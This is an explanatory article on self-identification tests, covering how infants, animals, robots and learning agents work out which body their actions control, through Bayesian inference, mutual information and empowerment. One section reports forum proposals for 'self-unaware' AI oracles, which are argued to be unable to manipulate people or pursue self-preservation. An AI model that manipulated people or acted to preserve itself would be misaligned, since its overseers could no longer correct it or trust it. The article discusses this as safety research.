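# Self-Identification Tests: Can a Learning Agent Tell Which Body It Controls?

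## What a self-identification test is

A self-identification test is a task that an agent can do reliably only if it finds out which of several bodies its own actions move. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists and AI researchers use these tests to study whether and how an agent tells its own body apart from everything else that moves in front of it.

A small example has most of the parts of a self-identification test. A grid, seen from above, contains four identical red squares and one green cell, which is the goal. At each attempt, the squares start in random places and one is randomly assigned to the agent. At every step the agent chooses to move up, down, left or right, and its square makes that move. The other three squares move by a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The agent reaches the goal only if its own square enters the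 green cell, and nothing happens if another square does. The attempt ends after thirty steps.

The agent can't identify its square by colour or position, so it has to act and watch how the squares move. Suppose it picks "left", with no walls in the way. Two squares go left, one goes up and one stays put. The agent's square must be one of the two that went left. The agent then picks "up", and only one of those two goes up. That square is the agent's, and the rest is ordinary navigation. An agent that instead picks a square at random and tries to steer it will choose the right one in a quarter of its attempts. It may still sometimes reach the goal by accident, which is why the definition includes the word "reliably" and why the limit on steps matters.

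### The learning agent and its body

Many of the programs researchers have tested this way are reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. *Using learning to control artificial avatars in human motor coordination tasks* (2018) describes the learning loop. The agent observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment changes. The agent then records the new state and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. It uses the reward to adjust its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to make the total reward as large as possible. An observation is what the agent perceives at one step, here a picture of the grid. The policy can be written as a function π: X → U, where X is the set of states and U the set of possible actions. In current work, it is usually a neural network whose internal numbers change during training. In the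 grid, the reward could be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 at every other step.

An episode is one attempt, from the starting positions to the goal or the time limit. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (2020) describes a way of building environments for learning agents in a video-game engine. A single piece of code, the "Task", defines the episode's start and end, the reward, and the agent's avatar, which is the body in the environment that the agent's actions move. A Task can create a new avatar for the agent or take over one that already exists. The environment, not the agent, therefore determines which body the agent controls, and an experimenter can change this setting.

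Training adjusts the policy over thousands of episodes or more. During the test the network often stays fixed, but the agent must still find its square again in each episode, because the answer changes. A policy that sees only the current picture cannot tell which of the four identical squares the agent controls. It also needs at least the previous picture and the agent's last action, which requires some form of memory. An agent can therefore fail the test simply because it lacks memory.

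The viewpoint matters too. In a first-person game, the whole picture turns when the player's character turns. A view from above or from the side shows the agent's body in the same way as every other body. In *The computational self*, the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul takes what she calls "the avatar problem" from games and argues that people solve the same problem in daily life, when they match what they see and feel against third-person representations of themselves. For example, someone who waves to find out which figure on a shop's security monitor is her is doing much the same thing as the agent in the grid.

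### Candidates, distractors and contingency

A candidate is any body that might be the avatar, as far as the agent can tell at the start. A distractor is a candidate that the agent does not control. One of the grid's four candidates is the avatar, and the other three are distractors.

The avatar differs from the distractors in its contingency, meaning that its movement depends on the agent's current or recent actions. Had the agent picked "up" instead of "left", the avatar would have gone up, and each distractor would have moved exactly as it did anyway. The agent never sees that alternative. At any one step it sees only whether a body's movement matched its action, and a distractor can match by chance. It therefore has to infer contingency from matches and mismatches over several steps, preferably with varied actions.

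Contingency also comes in degrees. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) compared a mirror with a toy from earlier infant research, an overhead mobile tied to a baby's leg by a ribbon. The mobile's motion follows the leg's in strength and timing but does not reproduce the kick, whereas a mirror image reproduces it almost perfectly. They suggested that perfect contingency may indicate that stimulation comes from oneself, and imperfect contingency that it comes from elsewhere. The distinction is also useful in grids, where a loose block that slides whenever the avatar walks into it depends on the agent's actions but is not the agent's body. The criterion is only a rough guide, though, because an avatar with noisy or sluggish controls is also imperfectly contingent.

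### Three things a self-model can be

A self-model is information that an agent holds about its own body and its effects, and uses to choose actions. Some writers use the term much more broadly than others. An essay in Aeon, following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, describes the human self as a mental model that organises percepts, memories, feelings and facts about the embodied "me". A task with four squares could not test all of that. Work on self-identification mostly deals with three narrower things: a marker, a predictor and a lasting record.

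A marker amounts to a label on one body in the scene that means "this is the one I move". De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, who built the "self-finding" video games of *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), start from a minimal notion of self of this kind, in which an agent represents its body at a place and a time and marks it as the one taking the actions. They treat placing the marker as an inference that any agent has to keep making. In the grid, for example, squares cross paths, and an agent that has marked the wrong one has to move its marker.

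A predictor models how the body responds, so that given an action it can predict what the agent will observe next. Roboticists call it a forward model. Psychologists have used the same idea to explain the sense of agency, the experience of being the author of a movement. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of methods for studying how people experience artificial limbs, describes their "comparator model". An intended action produces a motor command and a copy of that command, called the efference copy. An internal model uses the copy to predict the sensory consequences. If the prediction matches the actual feedback, the person attributes the action to herself. The essay in Aeon gives a simpler example, an electric fish that can tell whether a small disturbance in the field around it came from a flick of its own tail or from prey.

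A lasting record is information about oneself that survives a change, such as a gap in time or a switch to another body. Hirata, Fuwa and Myowa (2017) tested for something like this in *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image* by showing chimpanzees delayed video of themselves. They argued that recognising oneself in delayed footage, unlike recognising oneself in a mirror, may indicate a concept of self that extends across time and space. The "minimal self" of the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Shaun Gallagher, as the Aeon essay presents it, covers ownership of a body and agency over actions but deliberately leaves out awareness of persisting in time.

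These can fail separately, so a test can distinguish them. If the experimenter gives the agent a different square halfway through but leaves the controls alone, the predictor is still right about what "left" does, but the marker is on the wrong body. If the experimenter instead swaps left and right, the marker is still right but the predictor is wrong. The plain version of the grid requires a marker, or something that serves the same purpose, and just enough of a predictor to know that "left" should look like leftward motion. It doesn't require a lasting record, since the agent can start from nothing in every episode.

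### From mirrors to controls

The tests descend from the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in *Chimpanzees* (1970) and explained at more length in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He left each chimpanzee alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. Then he anaesthetised the animal and painted a red, odourless dye on one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear, where it could not see the marks directly. Once the animal recovered, he counted how often it touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. He took more touching with the mirror as evidence of self-recognition. As a control, he also marked chimpanzees that had never seen themselves in a mirror.

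Gallup's mirror test is best known for its dye, but it also rests on an argument about control. Gallup argued that an animal's behaviour determines what its reflection does, so the animal always has a basis for predicting and controlling the reflection. The reflection never initiates an encounter. In principle, an animal could work out from this alone whose body it is looking at. Infant researchers applied this argument without the dye. Bahrick and Watson, for example, sat babies in front of two screens, one showing a live picture of the baby's own legs and the other a recording of another baby's legs.

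Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, pointed out a problem with the dye test. The animals that passed had all been observed without the mirror first, usually within hours of the anaesthetic, so they might have touched their faces more later simply because they were waking up. She proposed that experimenters compare how often animals touch marked spots and matching unmarked ones, with and without the mirror, and keep observers out of the room. Grid tests don't involve anaesthetic, but they need their own controls to rule out other ways of succeeding. Her other objection is harder to address. She held that even a clean pass would show only that an animal can use a mirror to get information about its body, not that it has a self-concept, and the same limit applies to an agent that finds its square in a grid.

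The mark test also assumes a certain kind of body. Gallup thought porpoises were an intriguing case because of their large and complex brains, but saw that it would be difficult to devise an objective test "for an animal with only flippers instead of arms and fingers". A policy trained on a grid has no fingers, no face to mark, and usually no language for answering questions. When an AI system does have language, its answers are hard to interpret. The Aeon essay mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5 denies having a sense of self, but a model trained on human writing could produce a denial or an affirmation without checking whether it was true. A test based on control requires only that the agent can choose among actions and observe some of their effects.

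Work on mirror tests also continues. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) adapts the test for vision-language agents, which choose actions based on images and text. The agent is in a room with a reflective surface and several coloured cubes, and it must find out its own body colour and go to the matching cube. In one condition the mirror is missing, so the agent has no visual evidence of its colour and can only guess. In another, the agent must work out which reflection its own actions control, which makes this condition a self-identification test in the sense used here.

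### Five ways to make the test harder

Experimenters can complicate the four-square grid in several ways. Extra candidates make a lucky guess less likely and give the agent more bodies to rule out. A replay is a distractor that repeats recorded behaviour, possibly the agent's own, so it can move like the agent without responding to the agent's current actions. A copy is a distractor controlled by a second instance of the agent's policy, which reacts to events as the agent would and may choose the same action at the same time. An action delay adds a fixed or random lag between choosing an action and seeing its effect, so an agent that checks each movement against its latest action is checking against the wrong action. Control remapping changes which action produces which movement, so an agent that still expects "left" to move it left may rule out its own body.

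### Systems without a self-model

Some proposals for safer AI depend on systems that have no model of themselves. For example, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum post that its author labelled preliminary brainstorming, proposes a system that predicts data about the world and whose world-model does not specially mark the system itself, its parts or its effects. The author argues that such a system could not engage in manipulation or self-preservation because it would not know that it exists. To steer events on purpose, it would need to know both what it is doing and how that affects the world, and the proposal is to prevent it from knowing the first.

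The post classes a traditional reinforcement learning agent as self-aware because the agent's models have a special concept of "its own actions". By that standard, an agent in the grid counts as self-aware before it has made a move, when it does not yet know which square is its own. A commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but disputed that anyone knows how to build one. A system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it affects the world, so a self-model may form whether or not the designer wants one, and the commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. Another forum post, *Does robust agency require a self*, suggests that a narrow system such as AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, may manage without a sense of self, but that this may be less true of systems that have to generalise.

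The absence of a self-model can count as a safety property only if someone checks for it, and a designer's intention to leave one out is not enough. Self-identification tests are one candidate for systems that act, though not for pure predictors, which have no avatar to find. The tests are better at detecting a self-model than at ruling one out. If an agent reliably finds its square in a setting where no other strategy would work, it has something that functions as a marker. An agent that fails may have no marker, but it may also have too little memory, or it may never have been rewarded during training for looking for its own body.

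## How matching actions to movements singles out one body

The agent in the four-square grid finds its square by crossing off the ones that move the wrong way. This is a simple case of Bayesian inference, in which an agent gives every possibility a degree of belief and revises those beliefs as evidence comes in. A person or a neural network may do something cruder, but the Bayesian calculation shows how many steps the task needs and what makes a distractor hard to rule out.

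### One round of the calculation

Suppose there are n candidates. Before the first action the agent has no reason to favour any of them, so it gives each a belief of 1/n. It then chooses an action, a, and watches how every body moves. For each candidate i, it works out how probable the observed movement xᵢ would be if that body were the avatar, and how probable it would be if that body were a distractor. It multiplies its belief in the candidate by the ratio of the two, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Finally it divides all the beliefs by their new total, so that they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule for the case:

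new belief in i = bᵢLᵢ / (b₁L₁ + b₂L₂ + … + bₙLₙ), where Lᵢ = p(xᵢ | a) / q(xᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the old belief in candidate i. The forward model, p(x | a), is the probability that the avatar makes movement x after action a, and q(x) is the probability that a distractor makes that movement. The formula includes distractors because exactly one candidate is the avatar, so supposing that square A is the avatar means supposing that B, C and D are not. Cancelling the terms common to all four suppositions leaves the ratio. The formula assumes that distractors move independently of the agent and of one another.

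Now suppose the agent knows the controls, its own square always obeys them, and each distractor picks one of the four directions at random. A body that moves as predicted has a likelihood ratio of 4 (1 divided by 1/4), and a body that moves any other way has a ratio of 0. The agent starts by assigning each square a probability of 1/4 of being its own. It presses "left", and only A and C go left, so their probabilities rise to 1/2 and B and D are ruled out. It then presses "up", and only C goes up, so the probability for C becomes 1.

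Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, had a humanoid robot called Nico run a similar calculation. For every object in view, Nico calculated how likely it was to be Nico itself, another animate being, or something inanimate. Its only evidence was whether its motors were running and whether the object was moving. After watching its own arm for four minutes, Nico put the probability of seeing its own body move at 0.73 with the motors running and 0.11 without. For inanimate objects, the probability of seeing motion was about 0.02. One moment of motion with the motors running therefore favoured "self" over "inanimate" by about 37 to 1, enough to make "self" the more probable of the two even though they started at 0.1 and 0.8. When Nico faced a mirror, it classed its reflection as "self" after one complete movement of its arm. Nico judged each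 object separately, so its arm and its reflection could both count as "self", whereas in the grid raising the probability of one square lowers the probability of the others.

### How many steps it takes

The match rate is the probability that a distractor moves, by chance, as the agent's avatar would at a given step. For random movers in the grid it is 1/4, so the probability that a given distractor matches at all t steps is 4⁻ᵗ. After t steps, an average of 3 × 4⁻ᵗ of the three distractors have not been ruled out, and the probability that all three have been is (1 − 4⁻ᵗ)³.

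| Steps taken | Average number of distractors left | Chance of having ruled out all three | Chance of guessing the right square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 98% |

The last column applies to an agent that must name a square and picks at random among the squares not yet ruled out. An ideal agent therefore needs only two or three of its thirty steps to find itself. If a trained agent regularly needs fifteen, the delay has some cause other than a lack of evidence.

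A distractor with match rate m remains a candidate after t steps with probability mᵗ, so an average of k × mᵗ remain out of k such distractors. The number of distractors matters much less than their match rate. To get the average below 0.05, an agent needs three steps against three random movers and only six against a hundred. Against three distractors with a match rate of 0.9, it needs 39 steps, more than the grid allows. If the match rate is 1, no number of steps is enough. Replays and copies of the agent can have match rates close to 1.

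The rule also assumes that a match at one step doesn't make a match at the next more likely. A square that drifts in one randomly chosen direction for the whole episode breaks this assumption. It has a one in four chance of drifting left, and if it does, an agent that only presses "left" will never rule it out, though pressing "up" once would.

Real bodies don't always make the move the agent chooses. Suppose the avatar does so 90% of the time and otherwise takes one of the other three directions at random. A match then multiplies the odds that a body is the avatar rather than a random mover by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, while a mismatch multiplies them by about 0.13. In the example above, the agent assigns 48% each to A and C after "left", and about 2% each to B and D. After "up", it assigns 96% to C and most of the rest to A.

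The Bayesian agent never rules out a body completely, which helps when the controls are noisy. An agent that ruled out each body at its first mismatch would discard its own square within three steps in 27% of episodes. The Bayesian agent recovers because two matches more than make up for one mismatch.

The agent can still be badly wrong if it misjudges how the distractors move. For example, a distractor might make the avatar's intended move 80% of the time and otherwise pick among the other three moves. If one body makes the intended move and another doesn't, an agent that assumes distractors move randomly will favour the first by 27 to 1, when the correct odds are only 2.25 to 1.

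### Probing and pursuing the goal

The agent learns more from moves that the distractors rarely make. Most distractors move in some directions more often than others. Suppose they go right half the time and otherwise choose equally among the other three directions. If the agent presses "right", each distractor has a one in two chance of matching, compared with one in six if the agent presses "left". Every action would be equally informative if the distractors were equally likely to move in any direction.

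Statisticians use a measure of this to choose between experiments. They express uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Four equally likely candidates amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, and a certain answer has 0 bits. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the information gain from an experiment as the fall in entropy once the result is known. Since nobody knows the result beforehand, they calculate the expected information gain, which is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to a 1956 proposal by the statistician Dennis Lindley, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in the field.

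Each action in a self-identification test gives the agent evidence about which body it controls, and some actions give more than others. With the right-leaning distractors, "right" has an expected information gain of 0.78 bits and "left" has 1.53 bits. If the agent could also stand still while the distractors always moved, standing still would yield the full 2 bits in one step. The agent should redo the calculation after each step, because its beliefs have changed. Rainforth and colleagues note that choosing step by step usually works better than fixing the whole sequence in advance. They also caution that the method depends on how well the model matches reality. An agent that misjudges how its distractors move will choose its actions badly and misread the results.

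Expected information gain doesn't take the goal into account. Probing uses steps the agent could have used to walk to the green cell, and a move in the wrong direction can waste two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. Often the agent doesn't have to choose between probing and progress, because walking towards the goal also produces evidence. If all four squares start to the left of the goal, "right" is a sensible first move whichever square the agent controls.

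A separate probe becomes useful when the moves that lead to the goal reveal little about which body the agent controls. Suppose the distractors in that layout go right 90% of the time. Each press of "right" makes progress, but on average 2.7 of the three distractors match it, whereas only 0.1 would match a press of "up". The agent can still wait while every candidate needs to go right, because knowing which one it controls wouldn't change its next move. Once the candidates need different moves, for example because one is level with the goal and another is two rows below it, using two steps to probe is better than steering the wrong square for ten. If the agent has no steps to spare, a detour guarantees failure, so it should act as if it controls the most likely candidate. A fully rational agent would compare whole plans by their expected reward, including the value of what it would learn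 on the way.

People seem to test their control more when they don't already assume they have it. In *Control over self and others' face* (Wen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), 20 participants animated an on-screen face by moving their own heads and faces. The face was either the participant's or an experimenter's, and it followed either the participant's movements alone or an average of the participant's and the experimenter's. Participants moved more, and in more varied ways, when the face was the experimenter's. They also reported more control over that face than over their own, although the measured errors were slightly larger for the experimenter's face.

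Wen and colleagues explain this by proposing that seeing one's own face creates a belief in control, which makes people sensitive to small errors, while an unfamiliar face makes them explore. The first part fits the Bayesian calculation. If the agent expects its avatar to match its actions 99% of the time instead of 90%, a match counts only slightly more in a body's favor (3.96 instead of 3.6), but a mismatch counts ten times as heavily against it. The evidence for the second part is weaker. The participants may have moved more to gather information, or perhaps because they found it more fun to move somebody else's face.

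### When the controls are unknown

The likelihood ratio requires a forward model. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar game controller doesn't have one, yet can still notice that one figure on the screen responds to the buttons. Mutual information measures this kind of dependence without assuming what any button does. Between the agent's actions A and one body's movements X, it is

I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A)

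where H(X) is the uncertainty about the body's movement and H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the agent uses all four actions equally often, a perfectly obedient avatar scores 2 bits. It would score the same if "left" moved it up and "up" moved it right, so long as the mapping stayed fixed. A random mover scores 0. So does a stationary body, since there is no uncertainty about its movement to begin with. The avatar that obeys 90% of the time scores 1.37 bits, which is also the average evidence per step, in bits, that its movements provide for its being the avatar and not a random mover.

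Expected information gain is also a mutual information, but between the identity of the avatar and the movements that follow a given action. The agent can use it to judge how useful a probe will be, and can use I(A; X) to judge how closely a particular body follows its actions.

Yang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control*, found a robot arm in a camera image without knowing its shape or its controls. They sent the arm about 100 small random commands over 20 seconds, tracked points across the image and scored each point by I(A; X), the mutual information between the commands and the point's motion. The highest-scoring points were nearly always on the last part of the arm or the tool it held. A simpler method, which chose the points that moved furthest, did very poorly, even when nothing else in view moved.

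Kemp and Edsinger (2006), in *What Can I Control?*, grouped similar-looking image patches and compared each group's location with the robot's arm position, rather than with its commands. A person was waving and handing over objects at the same time. The group whose location depended most on the arm's position consisted mainly of pictures of the robot's hand.

Identification takes longer when the agent doesn't know the controls. Suppose the agent presses each of its four buttons once. If it knows the controls, a random mover has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all four presses. If it knows only that each button has its own direction, a random mover passes whenever it goes in four different directions, which has a probability of about 9%. The agent then has to press the buttons again and see which body moves the same way for each button as before. A short random sequence can easily look like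 a consistent response, which is also why mutual information estimated from a few steps tends to be too high.

### Empowerment

Mutual information depends partly on how the agent chooses to act. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of what the agent could do. They treated the path from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel, and defined empowerment as that channel's capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of actions could achieve:

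empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A stands for an action or a sequence of actions, and S for the sensor reading afterwards. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment is 0 bits if actions change nothing and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes. In open space, an agent that sees which square it is on has 2 bits of empowerment over one step. Over two steps, its sixteen possible action sequences lead to only nine squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues point out that actions with the same effect, such as "left, up" and "up, left" here, can count as one.

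A later introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment* (2013), explains that the action distribution that achieves the maximum is only part of the calculation and need not describe how the agent behaves. Later versions define the channel differently. For example, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far and counts the whole trajectory, not just its endpoint.

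Empowerment measures an agent's influence over everything it senses, including blocks it pushes as well as its own body, and was not designed to find an avatar. Using it to compare candidates would require calculating it separately for each body's position, which in the grid gives 2 bits for the avatar and 0 for every distractor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows this kind of restriction, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count, but notes that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several agents that interact. Empowerment also differs from knowing which body is one's own. An agent shut in a one-cell room has no empowerment, even if it watched its square go in and knows which one it is.

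### Where matching breaks down

Walls can make an agent reject its own body. When its square is against the left wall, pressing "left" doesn't move it, and an agent that expects leftward motion will count this as a mismatch. If each bump counts as much as any other mismatch in the 90% example, three bumps divide the odds on the agent's own square by more than 400. The agent can avoid this error by taking each candidate's position into account when predicting its movement, so that a square against the left wall matches "left" by staying still.

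Even then, the agent loses some evidence. In the lower left corner, "left" and "down" both leave a square where it is. A random mover there stays put half the time, so a match by staying put multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4. The agent's one-step empowerment falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3, about 1.6. Beside a single wall, it remains 2 bits because staying put is a fourth distinct outcome.

Shared causes make a distractor look like the avatar. If the agent and a distractor are both heading for the green cell, their moves will often agree even though neither influences the other, so the mutual information between the agent's actions and the distractor's movements will be well above zero. Klyubin and colleagues call mutual information "acausal" because it is the same in both directions and can't show which variable drives the other. Channel capacity assumes complete control over the actions,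 which an agent can approximate by choosing some of its actions at random. A distractor walking to the goal will match those random actions only by chance.

Random actions don't help if the other bodies actually respond to the agent. *Developmental changes in action-outcome regularity perceptual sensitivity* describes a task in which a child moves a finger on a touchpad and three dots on a screen all start, stop and change speed with it. The child can't tell the dots apart by timing or speed, and has to use some other feature of the motion.

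An agent that hardly varies its actions gets little evidence about which body it controls. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so an agent that always presses "left" gets a score of 0 for every body, including its own. If it presses "left" 97% of the time and each other direction 1% of the time, the most any body can score is 0.24 bits. An agent that knows its controls can still rule out bodies that move randomly, because they will eventually fail to go left, but it can't rule out a distractor that also keeps going left. Training can make an agent's actions this repetitive, because an agent rewarded for reaching a goal quickly learns to walk in straight lines.

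## Robots and learning agents built to find what they control

Roboticists and AI researchers have built working systems based on these calculations. Most of the systems have to pick out a robot's arm or a game character in an ordinary scene by comparing signals that their designers chose in advance. Few have to choose from a row of identical bodies.

### Nico: self, other or inanimate

Nico, the humanoid robot from the previous section, has a camera in its right eye and a jointed arm. About nine times a second, its vision software lists the regions of the image that differ from the background and marks each one as moving or still. Nico also detects whether its motors are running. It uses these yes-or-no readings to classify each region as "self", "other" or "inanimate".

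Gold and Scassellati gave Nico three models of motion. In the first, an inanimate object occasionally appears to move, at random. In the second, Nico's own body moves mostly when its motors are running. In the third, another animate being works just as Nico does, except that Nico has to infer its motor state from its motion. For this third model, Nico reuses the probabilities it has learned about itself and estimates from its own behaviour how often motors start and stop. A model like this, with an unobserved state that changes over time, is called a hidden Markov model.

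If a person juggles while Nico's arm is at rest, each reading of motion has a probability of 0.11 under the "self" explanation. Under the "other" explanation, Nico infers that the juggler's "motors" are running, so the probability is close to 0.73. Each reading therefore favours "other" by up to 6.6 to 1. Nico's reflection favours "self" instead, because it starts and stops moving when Nico's motors do. The "self" explanation predicts those changes, while the "other" explanation can only adjust after they happen.

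Gold and Scassellati ran the experiment 20 times. In each run, Nico started with uninformative probabilities of 0.5 and watched its own arm for four minutes, without a mirror and without being told which region was the arm. The arm made a one-second sweep about every five seconds, while students walked past in the corridor. The researchers then stopped Nico from learning further and showed it a mirror, and afterwards Gold, who sat almost still, drank water and juggled. Nico classified both the reflection and Gold correctly in every run.

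Nobody in the experiment tried to move in time with Nico, as an identical robot running the same program might. Nico also ignores the direction of movement. In the four-square grid, where every square usually moves at every step, all four would fit the "self" explanation equally well.

Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that Nico did not complete a full mirror test, because it did not learn what it looks like or use its reflection to reach for a mark on its body. They think both abilities would be fairly easy to add, and suggest that the mirror test may measure how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback rather than its self-awareness. They also note that Nico needed four minutes, while children take nearly two years to recognise themselves in mirrors. One explanation they offer is that humans and other primates learn more complicated models of how their bodies move.

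In *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, Nico's designers, Gold and Scassellati, had already used the time delay between a robot's action and the motion it sees. Stoytchev's *Self Detection In Robots* uses the same cue. The Bayesian version makes far fewer errors than Gold and Scassellati's delay-based method when a person moves at the same time as the robot.

### Domo: where things are, not when they move

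Domo, the robot in Kemp and Edsinger's study, found its hand without using timing. Its attention software selected ten patches from each camera image, favouring fast-moving, roughly rounded shapes such as hands and heads. Kemp and Edsinger grouped the patches by colour, sorted the arm's joint angles into nine typical postures, and scored each group by the mutual information between its location and the posture. The robot's hand scores high because it is in a different place for each posture, while a person's face scores low because it tends to stay in the same place whatever the robot's arm does.

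Kemp and Edsinger tested the method on two data sets, recorded in interactions of about a minute each. More than half of the selected patches showed part of the person, and over 30% showed part of the robot. The robot's hand ranked first whether they sorted the patches into two, ten or twenty groups. The calculation also produced a crude forward model, because the top-ranked group's usual location for a given posture predicts where the hand will appear. They illustrated these predictions on sample images but did not report an average error.

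The attention software made the problem easier because it already searched for things like hands. The measure would also give a high score to anything that moves with the robot's hand, such as an object in its grip or a person's hand following it. Yang and colleagues scored tracked points by mutual information, then used the highest-scoring points to steer a robot using its camera.

### A model of two-month-old infants

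More recent work uses learning agents to explain how an interest in contingency might develop. *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants* (Spisak, Benad and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Rochat and Striano. In that experiment, babies sucked on a pacifier that made a sound whenever they pressed it harder than a set threshold. In one condition the pitch rose and fell with the pressure, and in the other it was random. Two-month-olds pressed close to the threshold more often when the pitch followed their pressure, but newborns showed no such difference.

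The simulated infant has two neural networks. One takes the most recent sounds as input and produces a sucking pressure, and the other predicts the next sound. Training penalises wrong predictions, repeated sounds and departures from a habitual sucking rhythm. Spisak and colleagues also built a version that learns by reinforcement, with rewards based on the same three factors. They simulated 20 infants per age group with each version.

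A search through combinations of settings suggested that only memory helped both versions distinguish the two conditions. Spisak and colleagues therefore let the simulated two-month-olds remember five sounds and the newborns only one. In the first version, 12 of the 20 two-month-olds pressed near the threshold significantly more often when pitch varied with pressure, as did two of the newborns. In the reinforcement version, nine two-month-olds and four newborns did so.

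This is weaker evidence for the role of memory than it looks. Spisak and colleagues chose memory because it increased presses near the threshold, so the simulations' success on that measure was partly built in. The older group, unlike the newborns, also preferred new sounds. In the original findings, two-month-olds also pressed less hard on average when pitch followed pressure. In the reinforcement version, this difference was larger in the simulated newborns, the opposite of the original pattern. Spisak and colleagues call this a partial replication in their results but a full one in their discussion.

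The task is also quite different from self-identification. The simulated infant has no bodies to choose between, and even in the random condition it controls whether a sound occurs, though not its pitch. The model is still useful because it contains no rule for deciding what belongs to the infant. The difference in behaviour comes from more general pressures to predict and vary sounds.

### Which pixels depend on the action?

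Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, gave AI researchers a large collection of small worlds in which most of the screen ignores the player. In *Freeway*, for example, the player moves a chicken across a road while cars drive past. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, defined the "contingent regions" of the screen as the pixels whose next colour depends on the player's next action:

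C(h) = {(x, y) : oᵃ(x, y) ≠ oᵇ(x, y) for some actions a and b}

Here h is the history of the game so far, and oᵃ(x, y) is the colour that the pixel at (x, y) will have if the player takes action a.

An agent in the middle of a game can't check this definition, because it sees the result of only one action. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, can save the game, try an action, restore the game and try another. Bellemare and colleagues used an emulator this way to label blocks of pixels as contingent or not. They took the starting points from recordings of human play and added stretches of 300 random actions. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the labels from the colours around each point in the current and previous frames.

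Across 51 games, the predictor was right about 97% of the time on average. This figure makes the predictor look better than it is, because the player controls only a small part of the screen in many games, and a predictor that marked nothing as contingent would also score well there. On average, only 40% of what the predictor marked as contingent really was, and it found 57% of what was actually contingent. Bellemare and colleagues attribute these lower figures to the use of blocks, which blur the edges of a region. They report that the predictor still found the area around the avatar in every game that had one.

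A second method, which did not need saved games, learned how likely each pixel was to change colour after each action and marked the pixels whose predictions differed enough between actions. It was less accurate, partly because no single threshold suited every game. The best threshold for *Beam Rider* was a hundred times the best one for *Space Invaders*.

To locate the avatar, the system assumed that the player controls only one and that it moves smoothly, then tracked the likely centre of the contingent region. It gave the estimated location to a reinforcement learning agent as extra input. With the first method and one set of basic inputs, adding the location significantly improved the agent's score in 17 of 46 new games and lowered it in 7. With another set of basic inputs, it improved the score in 22 games and lowered it in 6.

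The failures show that an agent can affect things that are not part of its body. Missiles count as contingent although they are separate from the avatar. In *Asterix*, the agent's actions affected the icons that show its remaining lives, which Bellemare and colleagues believe confused the tracker. In scrolling and first-person games, large parts of the screen change with every action, so finding the largest contingent region does little to locate the avatar.

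### Recovering the action from two frames

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, located the avatar without saved games or labelled regions. They trained a neural network to infer which action was taken between two successive frames, a task called inverse dynamics.

Inverse dynamics favours the pixels that the agent controls. In the four-square grid, a network that has to recover "left" from two pictures gets the answer by looking at the avatar. Looking at a random mover doesn't help at all. The uncertainty about the action A that remains after looking at region X is

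H(A | X) = H(A) − I(A; X)

so the region that best predicts the action is also the one with the highest mutual information with it. A forward model of *Freeway* would have to predict the cars as well as the chicken. An inverse model can ignore the cars.

Choi and colleagues divided the screen into a grid of 9 by 9 cells. For each cell the network produces a set of scores e, one per action, based on the cell's contents and how they have changed. It also gives each cell an attention weight α, and the 81 weights add up to 1. The network then combines the scores into probabilities for the possible actions:

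p(action) = softmax(Σ αᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training compares the network's prediction with the action the agent took. The network makes fewer errors when it gives informative cells more weight, so the cell with the largest weight becomes an estimate of the avatar's location.

The method has trouble when different actions produce the same picture. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, pressing a direction in mid-jump has no effect. An agent that has come to prefer a few actions also provides less varied training data. Choi and colleagues added a training term that discourages the network from concentrating its attention when it can't recover the action, and they also trained each cell's scores separately.

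In four games, the researchers compared the estimated location with the true one, read from the game's memory. The estimate was typically one or two cells away. The error rose when the agent entered a new room and soon fell again.

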